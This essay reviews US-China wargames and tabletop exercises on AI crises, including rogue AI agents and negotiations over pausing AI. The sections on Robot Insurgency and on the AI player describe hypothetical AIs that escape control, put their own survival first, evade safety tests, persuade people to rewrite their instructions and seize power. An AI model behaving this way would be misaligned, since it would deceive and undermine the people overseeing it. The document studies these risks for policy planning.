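The former officials who took part included deputy secretaries and other political appointees from several administrations. In two of the groups, current or former principals (senior decision-makers) played roles they knew from experience. The organisers invited people from the Departments of War (legally still the Department of Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. The analysts came from RAND, universities and other think tanks.

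The organisers first sought officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. They later added others from national security agencies, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The participants may therefore have found a rogue AI more believable than the average official would. But the third group consisted mostly of junior analysts and the fourth entirely of current and former officials, and both gave the same advice about China, which is some evidence that the advice did not depend on the kind of participant.

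### An attack that nobody can trace

The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026 with a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that run water and power supplies. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruptions across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world.

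When the exercise begins, the government cannot establish who is responsible. Officials are considering military action against states that seem to be implicated. They also suspect AI agents, and are considering shutting down digital systems to contain these agents and limit the economic damage.

All four groups doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown on that scale. They wanted to know which systems were most at risk and what to unplug first. Lacking anything better, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. They also asked whether more attacks were coming, and the uncertainty made them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

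### The attribution problem

Every group discussed who the most likely attacker was, because the answer determined what to do about China. If China had carried out the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent could spread.

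Smith and colleagues report that the first and last of these responses seemed mutually exclusive to participants. If Chinese leaders saw American forces gathering near Taiwan, they would conclude that Washington blamed them or intended to fight, and they might take any request for access to their networks as an attempt to spy. If the United States asked for help first and China turned out to be the attacker, American officials would have told an enemy which of their systems were down and given it time to act around Taiwan.

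Either mistake could be disastrous. If the United States treated a rogue agent as a Chinese attack, two nuclear powers would prepare for war with each other while the agent spread through both countries. If it treated a Chinese attack as a rogue agent, it might leave Taiwan exposed. Waiting for certainty also does harm, since in the scenario the government takes a week to learn what happened, and the agents spread in the meantime.

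If the attacker was an AI agent, participants also wanted to establish quickly where it came from, who owned it, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. If it had escaped by accident from a Chinese company, China would not have committed an act of war, but its officials might hide what they knew to avoid blame. If it had escaped from an American company, the United States would be asking China to help clean up an American accident, possibly after threatening China over it.

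The government would need help even to investigate. Many participants noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might need to partner with AI developers to analyse the agents. Officials would also depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks for information about what the agents were doing.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* draws on seven later games about a Chinese influence campaign that turns to physical attacks. Players had similar trouble deciding who was responsible and how to respond in time for the decision to be useful.

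The Robot Insurgency groups did identify some "no-regret" measures worth taking whoever was responsible. They could strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

A call to Beijing arguably belongs on that list. In the scenario, similar attacks have struck around the world, so Chinese engineers may well have evidence that American investigators lack. A guilty government could lie, but investigators could check its account against their own data. Participants wanted a line to Beijing mainly for use against a confirmed rogue AI, but it might be even more useful a week earlier, when they still need to find out whether China is responsible for the attacks.

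### One week later

In the second turn, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through machines and control systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They are undermining economies and armed forces, they do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

All four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics with a burst of energy. Participants wanted to capture copies of the agents for study and to understand the agents' motives well enough to communicate with them. They thought much of the country's critical infrastructure might be hard to repair, so they asked for backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

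Participants in every group said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. The after-action report describes this cooperation only in general terms, but governments would at least have to close off networks together, because an agent that survives in one country can return to another. Many of the robots in the United States may also be imports, so the government would need foreign manufacturers, some of them almost certainly Chinese, to help shut the robots down.

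By the time the players were most willing to cooperate, however, the rogue agent had spread so far that many of them thought it might be nearly impossible to fight effectively. Locking down networks would have worked best during the first week, when the players still suspected China and were discussing how to deter it.

In all four groups, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted plans to keep research going during such a crisis. The participants did not propose to stop developing AI, and the capabilities and plans that Smith and colleagues list include neither a mutual pause nor a chip deal. Chinese officials might well decide to continue their own research for the same reason. Both governments would then be rushing to build powerful cyber AI during a shared emergency, and neither could easily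 tell whether the other's was only for defence.

### The request for a back channel

All four groups said it would help to develop a back channel with China on rogue AI before a crisis. Officials on both sides could use it to learn about the threat and later to coordinate a response. If they had only a phone line and had never discussed rogue AI, an American caller would have to explain the danger during the emergency and convince a suspicious Chinese counterpart that the warning was not a cover for an American operation.

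The groups also wanted plans for setting up wider diplomatic cooperation quickly, against either a hostile state or a rogue AI.

The governments could build on earlier commitments. In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) treats this agreement as modest but a possible foundation for talks on restraint in other uses of advanced AI. In September 2026, the two governments promised each other an emergency channel for AI incidents.

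A mixed group can easily support a back channel because it doesn't commit anyone to an entente. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, recommends diplomatic channels on AI with both allies and China, with the possible emergence of AGI on the agenda. It also recommends keeping American technology from helping China's AI development and running an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against that development. A government could easily want all of these, so the agreement among the Robot Insurgency groups doesn't mean that they would have accepted a deal that required them to give up more.

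### What stood in the way

Participants thought international communication would be difficult to set up in the short time the scenario allowed, which was a large part of why they wanted channels and plans in place beforehand.

Even an existing channel might fail. One group pointed out that a rogue agent like the one in the second turn would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary communication unreliable. The group wanted secure and trusted equipment for coordinating the response. Smith and colleagues attribute this point to only one of the four runs, but it affects the request that all four groups made. An agent that controlled a network might block a message to Beijing, alter it or send a false one, so a back channel for this kind of emergency would need a connection that the agent couldn't reach.

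Participants also feared that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis while the United States was distracted, and they asked for "flexible deterrence options" to discourage this. The precaution is reasonable, but it brings back the attribution problem in a milder form. Even after learning that China was innocent, the president would be warning China off while asking for its help.

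Americans would find it hard to judge how China would interpret such warnings. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise between an American and a Chinese team. The Americans believed they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat. The Robot Insurgency groups could recommend both deterrence and a back channel without finding out whether one would undermine the other. A working channel might let American officials explain their military movements, but that would help only if Chinese officials believed them.

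### Why the attitudes to Beijing differed

RAND's paper on incentives offers an explanation for the contrast between the two scenarios. It considers whether each of five security problems that AGI could create gives the United States and China reasons to fight, compete or cooperate. "Wonder weapons", such as a missile defence that cancels out a rival's nuclear deterrent, give them reasons for all three. A country without such a weapon might even feel it had to strike before its rival finished one. Broader shifts in economic and military power encourage both competition and cooperation. AI systems that act on their own mainly give the two governments reasons to cooperate, since neither can manage the danger alone.

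Two Moonshots raises the fear of wonder weapons and a shift in power, so it makes sense that participants split. Robot Insurgency ends with AI systems acting on their own, and the groups favoured cooperation. The exercises fit Mitre and Predd's five problems well, but they don't independently confirm them. Predd also co-wrote both after-action reports, so the scenarios probably reflect the same way of thinking about AGI.

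The design of Robot Insurgency also made cooperation easier to recommend. By the second turn, participants know from the scenario that China did not order the attack, whereas a real president would have an intelligence assessment that some of his advisers doubted. The agents are hostile to everyone and, as far as anyone knows, serve no state. In Two Moonshots, China's own decision is the problem, and nothing in the scenario clears China in the same way.

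The best evidence that the threat shaped attitudes to China comes from within the Robot Insurgency runs. The two scenarios had different participants, which could explain some of the contrast between them. But within a run, the same people discussed a forceful response if China was responsible and close cooperation if an AI was, then called cooperation vital once they knew it was an AI. Their general view of China presumably didn't change much in two hours, but their view of whether China had attacked them did.

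RAND has also developed games about the rivalry itself. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) deals with the effect of AGI on relations between states, and *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when competitors might attack each other's AI industries. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues planned new runs in which participants might be able to attribute the attack quickly, or in which the country had invested in protecting its infrastructure. Runs with faster attribution would show whether groups turn to Beijing sooner once they know it is innocent. An agent that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory would be a harder test, because groups would then need help from the government they held responsible.

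## Tabletop exercises built on AI 2027

RAND's groups could only recommend offers to Beijing. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, one player represents China and can refuse such offers, and another plays the AI systems, which may have their own goals. The project is an American nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. It says its main funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor.

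The exercise takes its setting from AI 2027, a scenario the project published in 2025, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, depending on the choices of groups such as the American and Chinese governments.

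### How the exercise works

Play begins in April 2027. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, and China has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so China can run its own copy. Both sides' research is speeding up. The AI Futures Project writes in *About Us* that this is the last moment in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The team thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a big way before a company has automated its research engineers, and it doubts that any company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. It expects major governments to consider extreme moves after April 2027.

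This is an awkward point to start negotiating, because China has already stolen the American company's most valuable property and it is too late for the players to make a deal before the race begins.

Organisers can move the starting date, and the cast varies between sessions. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* opens in January 2028, when an American company has an AI that works like a remote employee and matches its best engineers at coding. Its players take the roles of the US government, the leaders of a leading AI company, that company's safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems themselves. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a table of about a dozen people at which the US president had a chief of staff and one man represented the whole AI safety field. Another session had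 a role for Europe.

The Montréal list has one role for China and none for a Chinese company, so whoever plays China can decide quickly and speak for the whole country. An American president who wants a deal has to win the support of a company whose leaders and safety team are played by other people. Real Chinese leaders also have agencies and companies to manage, so the exercise probably makes it look easier than it is for Beijing to commit to a deal.

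A turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of game time. A full session lasts three or four hours, so it has room for eight turns at most. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. The Montréal organisers ask players to act as their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants. Whether a deal happens therefore depends heavily on what the players believe a president or a Chinese leader would do.

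It also depends on the facilitator. One player, who remembered a session of more than six hours, wanted accurate responses to people's creative strategies but felt that the facilitator had time only for quick, improvised rulings. This would be a particular problem for an ambitious treaty. If two players invent a new way to inspect data centres, "Reality" has a few minutes to decide whether it would detect cheating, even though specialists might disagree about that for years.

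The project held more than a dozen exercises, with hundreds of people, before it finished AI 2027. Its summary lists wargames among the things that informed the scenario. The project has since reported more than 30 sessions in total. Past players include journalists, congressional staff, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A session is meant for 8 to 14 people.

The exercises helped shape the AI 2027 scenario, which now influences them in turn. The Montréal organisers recommend it as background reading. A player who has just read a detailed story in which the race goes badly may find another race more "realistic" than a treaty, and the project could then take the result as confirmation of its story.

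### What the project reports about endings

The AI Futures Project describes how the games end but gives no tally. Most end with the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

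The project's description doesn't mention agreements between states, but it covers more than 30 games in one paragraph, so players may still have reached some. However, a session simulates at most two years, and if most sessions reach superintelligence within that time, a pause that lasts until the end of the game must be fairly unusual.

The evidence on deals therefore consists of individual accounts, which vary a lot in how much they reveal. Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, describes how his game began but not whether the president and China negotiated or how the game ended. The most informative account comes from a player in two sessions that made opposite assumptions about which government wanted to stop. The player doesn't disclose anyone's role because of the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify who was there.

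### An American president who wants a pause

In the earlier of the two sessions, the US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. The United States proposed an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily. The player mentions no trade in chips.

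The player says China was happy with almost any deal that gave it a share of the long-term future, because without one it would have lost to either the United States or the AI. The United States would have carried on and probably won the race, accepting some risk that the AI would take over.

The players agreed to a mutual pause, but the United States was strong enough to dictate the terms and, by design, already wanted to stop. Because the American president's determination was built into the game, the session could only test whether the rest of the world would go along with it.

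### A Chinese government that wants a pause

The players called the later session "Optimal China". This time it was the Chinese government that was competent and deeply worried, and it considered both extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the group expected them to in reality.

China pushed for a pause treaty and failed, and the AIs won easily. The player doesn't record the terms of any Chinese offer but says the effort failed because China had nothing to offer a United States that was ahead and unwilling to compromise. China would be in a difficult position if neither Washington nor the leading American company worried about an AI takeover, even while caring more about safety than the Americans and putting all its resources into closing the gap in computing power.

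Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. The game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which might be as few as three turns. He accepted that China's position was difficult but wanted to try again and see whether it could win by seeking a deal early. Early talks went better in Intelligence Rising, but each of its turns covered two years. A group that starts in April 2027 has very little time for early talks.

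The two games differed in more than the president's character. The AI's goals were drawn at random, so luck could have helped the humans in the first game and hurt them in the second. Two sessions are also far too few to separate the president's effect from the players' skill. Still, the player's explanation doesn't depend on luck, and it can be quantified.

### What a country that is behind can offer

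Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States has a 90% chance of winning an unrestrained race and China 10%. Whoever wins has a 30% chance of losing control of the AI, in which case both countries lose everything. A deal would reduce that risk to 5% and divide the benefits of AI in agreed shares.

For China, the race is worth 10% × 70%, or 7% of the total benefits. Because the deal is safer, a share of about 7.4% would be worth as much, so China should accept anything above that. A US president who believes in the danger values the race at 90% × 70%, or 63%, and gains from any deal that gives the US more than about 66%. The two governments can therefore settle on any American share between 66% and 93%.

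If the president thinks the danger is imaginary, he values the race at the full 90%, so he would want a larger share than that from a deal. China would still concede no more than 93%. The president would therefore gain less than three percentage points from a deal that required him to stop his own companies and trust a rival, and he may well refuse it.

| China's chance of winning the race | The president's view of the danger | American shares both could accept |
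|---|---|---|
| 10% | Real | 66–93% |
| 10% | Imaginary | 90–93% |
| 30% | Imaginary | 70–78% |

If the president sees no danger, the only real concession China can offer him is to give up its own chance of winning, which is worth little when that chance is small. As the bottom row shows, China has more to trade if its chances are better at an earlier stage, which supports Kokotajlo's advice. Another approach would be to change the president's mind about the danger, since his beliefs matter more in this example than China's chances do.

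The arithmetic holds only if governments can divide up the benefits of AI and trust each other to respect the division. It also leaves out threats. A country that can't offer much may still be able to make the race harder for the leader, which is presumably part of what playing "more aggressively" would mean. In the real world, China has some ways to do this, including its controls on mineral exports, but the player doesn't mention anyone using them in the game.

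Force did change the balance at one point in the game, when non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. The player doesn't say who fired them. Taiwan became even more important because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of the computing power that remained. If the world's stock equals 24 months of production (again an invented figure), a month of new chips adds about 4% to it, or about 17% once three-quarters of the stock has been destroyed.

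The player pointed out that this could happen without an attack, for instance if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip. An American lead based on chips already installed could then shrink quickly. China therefore has a reason to wait before accepting poor terms, while American leaders have a reason to settle while they are still ahead, but only if they see the change coming.

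### Hidden progress

At the start of this exercise, China holds a stolen copy of the American model. Even if both governments stopped training new models, each could secretly use the one it already has to design the next. An agreement to pause would therefore have to limit what existing systems are used for, which is harder to check than whether a new data centre has been built.

A company's public products are a poor guide to how advanced its AI is. In one phase of "Optimal China", the most advanced model wasn't available to the public, and a single AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of all the others. An inspector who looked only at released models would have badly underestimated the leading AI.

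The player doesn't explain how anyone verified the successful pause in the earlier game, and in Intelligence Rising somebody usually cheated. The omission is serious because a facilitator who assumes verification works removes one of the main reasons real governments might refuse a pause.

### When the AI is a player

The person who plays the AI first has to find out the AI's goals. Adler did this by rolling dice. His AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if it couldn't have both. Each round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable every round, including at training still more powerful systems. In "Optimal China", the possible goals were aligned, misaligned or a mixture of the two.

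The draw in that game produced an AI that strongly sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem in their safety tests because they mostly looked for outrageous behaviour that this AI would never have engaged in. This probably hurt diplomacy too, since China was trying to convince Washington that AI was dangerous and had no alarming American test results to cite.

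The AI could also influence the negotiators directly. The player concluded that once AI passes a certain level, everyone who matters strategically needs an AI adviser, and that the AIs use any conflict between humans to advance their own aims. They could in effect take over the world by persuasion while they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. Even an obedient AI could become dangerous, because people influenced by AI might rewrite its instructions to suit the AI's values.

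Talks on a pause are especially vulnerable to this, because each government would be asking an AI to help it work out whether the other is lying. A power-seeking AI would obviously benefit from persuading both that the other side will cheat. Since China starts with a copy of the American model, the two delegations could even be taking advice from the same system. The player doesn't claim that the AI sabotaged the talks in "Optimal China", and the American lead may have been enough to make them fail. But the danger grows with every turn, which is another reason to negotiate before the advisers become too persuasive.

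It was not always clear whom the AIs obeyed. The group took OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave as its guide. To the extent that the AI wanted to follow it, the AI put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever operates it, second. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, who physically controlled the computers and wrote those instructions therefore became important. Copies with different instructions often came into conflict. As in Intelligence Rising, the White House might then have been unable to enforce a promise of restraint.

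A reader of the player's account objected that a realistic game should have thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, since the same model behaves differently under different instructions. A participant replied that the game did have many, but that the five largest factions held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres, which all had essentially the same instructions, started as 20% of the AI population and at one point made up more than half. If the participant is right, a negotiator would have to worry about a handful of AI factions at most, but if the reader is right, an agreement with a few large actors would leave out many AIs with goals of their own.

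It is unclear how well a human can play such a character. Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's, which would make the game too easy for the humans. The player from "Optimal China" wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises, and if they aren't, the game is too hard. Each session's outcome also depends partly on how far the facilitator lets the AI player go.

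### AI 2040: a deal on paper

In 2026 the project published a second large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe its core as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The economy would still roughly double every year. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the plan includes pausing development for a couple of years.

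*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, does not mention the tabletop exercises. But the player who took part in two sessions compares the scenario in the first to Plan A, so at least one group has played something close to it.

The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues for writing policies out as stories, on the grounds that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. This exercise is useful, but it is a weaker test of a deal than a game, because the same writers choose both the American offer and the Chinese reply.

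In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called the Plan A scenario deliberately a bit optimistic about the American government's choices, since it assumes that officials do what the project recommends. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that everyone outside the United States behaves naturally and tries to thwart the plan when they have an incentive to. The successful session rested on much the same assumption about Washington, and both fail if it is wrong, so the session is weak support for the plan.

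Dave Friedman attacks this point in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Plan A makes the deal attractive to Beijing by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. The exercise suggests that he may be too pessimistic about Beijing, since China settled for very little when the alternative was losing outright. It didn't test his claim about Washington, because the US president in the exercise was willing to make a deal from the start.

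In a written negotiation quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban a certain kind of AI training if the United States does too. Practices become illegal everywhere once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining clout, considers them unsafe. The critic who quotes it objects that this isn't much of a deal, because it lets each side see what the other is doing and then the stronger one gets its way. In the game, other countries similarly declined to back China's counterproposal, whatever its merits, because they feared the United States. Such an agreement might last only until the balance of power changes.

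Another objection, from a reader who commented on the announcement, is that a deal with China may be incompatible with private ownership of the AI companies. The reader argued that a government would bargain with Beijing over superintelligence only if it took the technology seriously, and that such a government would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. This argument may be too simple, since governments regulate dangerous industries without owning them. But the struggle over the American company in "Optimal China" shows the kind of trouble the reader had in mind.

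In a passage that a commenter quoted on its blog, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a secret Chinese project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating on the agreement would not be worth trying. The commenter disagreed, because China might sign the agreement to slow the Americans down and would benefit from that even if its secret project failed.

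The 10% figure doesn't settle the matter in any case, because China's chance of winning an open race in the invented example above was also 10%. If a secret project offered nearly the same odds while the deal guaranteed China a share of the benefits, China would be tempted to run one unless the penalty for discovery was large enough to deter it. The United States would still have to be able and willing to impose that penalty after years of holding back. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, invited outsiders to investigate whether the plan is feasible. A tabletop exercise could help with this part of the question if the facilitator let China run a secret project and made the American players decide what to do when they found it.

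## Exercises in which a rival already has the capability, 2025–2026

In the AI Futures Project's plan, the main worry about China is a secret project that would probably fail. Several exercises from 2025 and 2026 put Washington in a worse position. In these scenarios, China already has or may have the better system, or so many states and groups are close to a dangerous capability that beating one rival would solve little.

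Earlier games suggest that a side whose rival already has the capability may well attack instead of asking for terms. In Intelligence Rising, the attacker was typically China, and according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the developers have grown more concerned about such attacks. RAND has since put Americans in the same position.

### Cyber Surprise

Cyber Surprise belongs to the same series as Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency. In 2025, Girven listed its report as forthcoming, and RAND published it in March 2026, covering six runs. In the scenario, China fields an AI for cyber operations that is better than anything the United States has. As in the rest of the series, any offer of a deal to Beijing would only be a recommendation.

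According to summaries of the report, participants preferred to acquire or disrupt the Chinese system and to build an American equivalent. They were less certain about involving allies.

The United States could try to steal China's AI, sabotage it or build an equivalent without China's consent, but each option has a weakness. Stealing an AI means copying it, so China would still have the original. American engineers could study the copy and close the security holes it exploits, but they couldn't stop China from using the system in the meantime. Sabotage might deprive China of the system for a while, but the saboteurs would be using inferior tools against a country that presumably defends itself with its best cyber AI. Building an equivalent is the least provocative option and probably the slowest.

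Negotiating would also be hard, because the United States would be asking China to limit a weapon in which China leads and would have little to offer in return within cyber operations. It could offer something else, such as access to chips, or ask for less, such as a promise not to attack hospitals or the systems that control nuclear weapons.

Checking such a promise would be difficult because a government that shows inspectors what its AI can break into also shows them what to repair. China could let the Americans count its missiles without making the missiles useless, but a list of unknown flaws in American software would lose its value once the Americans saw it.

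The participants' preferences don't necessarily rule out a later agreement. A country that has caught up has more to trade, so an American president might want to acquire or build an equivalent capability before negotiating. But China would have a reason to use its lead before losing it, and if it discovered an attempted theft, it might no longer want to negotiate.

The hesitation over allies makes sense for a plan involving theft or sabotage, because every additional government that knows about it makes a leak more likely. Allies could still help with defence, since an attack on a German or Japanese network may reveal how the Chinese system works before it is used against an American one. Washington would also need some of the same allies if it wanted to negotiate. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that advanced chip factories need, so an American promise to relax controls on chipmaking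 would be worth more to China if the Dutch and Japanese governments joined in.

Another RAND study, *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), gives diplomacy a more definite place. It offers guiding questions for governments that face AI systems able to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The questions cover work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. Theft and sabotage would fall mainly to the last two. A group with two hours may not get to the others, so the list could be a useful handout for players. Hodgson and colleagues also recommend more wargames, stronger critical infrastructure and wider access to AI expertise in government.

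### Tokens and targets

In July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives played *Red Kraken*, a more conventional cyber exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In the scenario, Beijing wants to move against Taiwan while cyberattacks on American transport networks delay the US deployment and create political pressure at home.

Each side divides a limited number of tokens among ten attack surfaces, meaning places where an attacker could get in or do damage. Five are traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concern the AI that increasingly runs such infrastructure. They include sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. A side wins if it has three more tokens than its opponent on a surface.

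Under this rule, the defender badly wants to know where the attack will come. Suppose each side has 30 tokens (an invented number). If the defender puts three on each of the ten surfaces, the attacker can put six on each of four surfaces and one on each of the other six. The attacker then wins four surfaces and the defender none.

If China credibly promised not to attack freight rail and airports, the result would change, because the defender could move six tokens to the remaining surfaces. China would lose two possible targets and face a stronger defence everywhere else, so it would presumably want something in return, even though the promise would not require it to give up any weapons. The defender would have to be very sure of the promise before leaving its railways unguarded.

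### Breakwater and the temptation to strike first

In Breakwater, RAND's game about attacks on a competitor's AI industry, two players represent rival AI powers, so a player decides whether and when to attack.

Two players who leave each other's data centres alone may have agreed to do so, but they may also fear retaliation or be waiting until they are stronger. The reason matters for the study of deals because restraint based on fear or weakness can end as soon as one side finds a way to attack safely, without anybody breaking a promise.

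RAND has also studied the problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Its paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike to a basic model of the race. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

A country that feels it must strike before its rival finishes a wonder weapon can't safely spend months on talks. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to hurry or to strike first.

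The effect of repeated rounds is more surprising, because repetition often makes cooperation easier by letting players punish cheating in later rounds. One likely reason this fails in an AGI race is that cheating may leave the victim too weak to retaliate.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points a year to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 5 points in the first year, after which the other country finds out and both race. Over ten years, restraint brings 30 points and cheating only 14, so both countries have good reason to keep the agreement. Now suppose the year of cheating may also produce a permanent lead, worth 5 points every year. Once the chance of such a lead exceeds about 44%, cheating brings more points on average, and the threat of a future race no longer deters a country that may have won by then.

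An agreement could still work if inspectors found the cheating within weeks, because a few weeks of cheating are less likely than a year to produce a permanent lead. In this example, faster detection would help the agreement more than greater patience or goodwill.

The model's final extension is more encouraging. It adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI whose goals conflict with people's. These dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. As in any model of this kind, the result depends on the payoffs the author chose, but it fits the way the Robot Insurgency groups turned to China once they knew an AI was to blame.

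### A Chinese AGI that may not exist

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that the think tank held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. A central difficulty was determining whether a Chinese system existed, which the United States has to know before it can sensibly steal, sabotage or negotiate over the system.

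Participants first heard about the institute's research on malicious use, system failures and cybersecurity. They then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later, they learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

Some participants played American departments and agencies, including the State Department and the CIA. Others played foreign actors, including China, so someone could have answered an American offer on China's behalf. The people playing China presumably came from the symposium's audience of officials, company staff, academics and think-tank researchers, so their answers would have reflected what such people expect of China.

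The scenario gave the American players reasons both to contact China and not to. Other countries need a warning if a laboratory has lost control of an AI, but if a foreign power is interfering, it may learn from the warning that its operation is working. A report that China has AGI makes the choice harder still, because the Americans may be revealing a weakness to a much stronger opponent.

The teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence, what response would be proportionate, and how to contain the danger legally and ethically. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that existing crisis responses may be unsuited to the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. It reports no method that solved the verification problem and no agreement between the players representing China and the United States. Peter Huang, who took part, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual"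 for such events and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one.

One report should not settle whether China has AGI. Suppose officials think, before any intelligence arrives, that there is a 10% chance it does. Their source raises the alarm 80% of the time when a country has AGI and 20% of the time when it doesn't. After one alarm, the chance that China has AGI is only about 31%, because a false alarm was more likely (18%) than a true one (8%). A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the chance to 64%, but one that merely repeated the first source would leave it at 31%.

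If the chance that China has AGI is 31%, a president who attacked its programme would probably be attacking a country without AGI. Asking Beijing would do much less damage if the report was wrong. The answer alone might not help, since China could deny having AGI whether or not this was true, or leave the question open to frighten its rivals. But contact might let China offer evidence, such as a supervised test of a system or access to records of how a data centre was using its chips. Chinese officials would have more reason to offer this if they knew the alternative was an attack based on a false report.

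### Preparing to steal AGI, and to talk

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. This is close to what the participants in Cyber Surprise preferred. The study rests on what it calls informed speculation rather than on a played exercise, so it doesn't show how China would react.

Alongside this proposal, CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China. It expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for some coordination, and it wants policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing one or the other. Theft and diplomacy could be compatible, because governments have long spied on countries they negotiate with. But stealing a country's most valuable technology goes beyond ordinary spying, and China would probably treat a successful theft as a reason to close those channels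 just when Washington most needed them.

The study divides the race into phases with different choices and risks: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, or both have it. CNAS's proposed exercise on stopping China deals with the time before China has AGI, while the theft would happen after China has it.

As proposed, the exercise would examine intervention and might leave out the alternatives. We would learn more about deal-making if organisers added a Chinese team and let the American team offer terms before attacking. They could then see whether a credible threat makes China more willing to accept a pause or leads it to hide its programme and speed up. American participants couldn't test this on their own, though they might be confident of either answer.

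CNAS also doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically. A country would have to apply it to particular tasks, at a worthwhile cost, before it produced wealth, power or influence, and this might not always work. If this took years, the country that was behind would have time to catch up or negotiate, which would weaken the case for desperate measures. In Two Moonshots, participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so a briefing on CNAS's argument might have changed some of their recommendations.

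The argument is less reassuring about a cyber AI like the one in Cyber Surprise. An AI built to break into networks may need far less preparation than a factory, which has to reorganise its work before AGI makes it much more productive. A general delay in AGI's economic benefits would not protect a power grid from an early attack.

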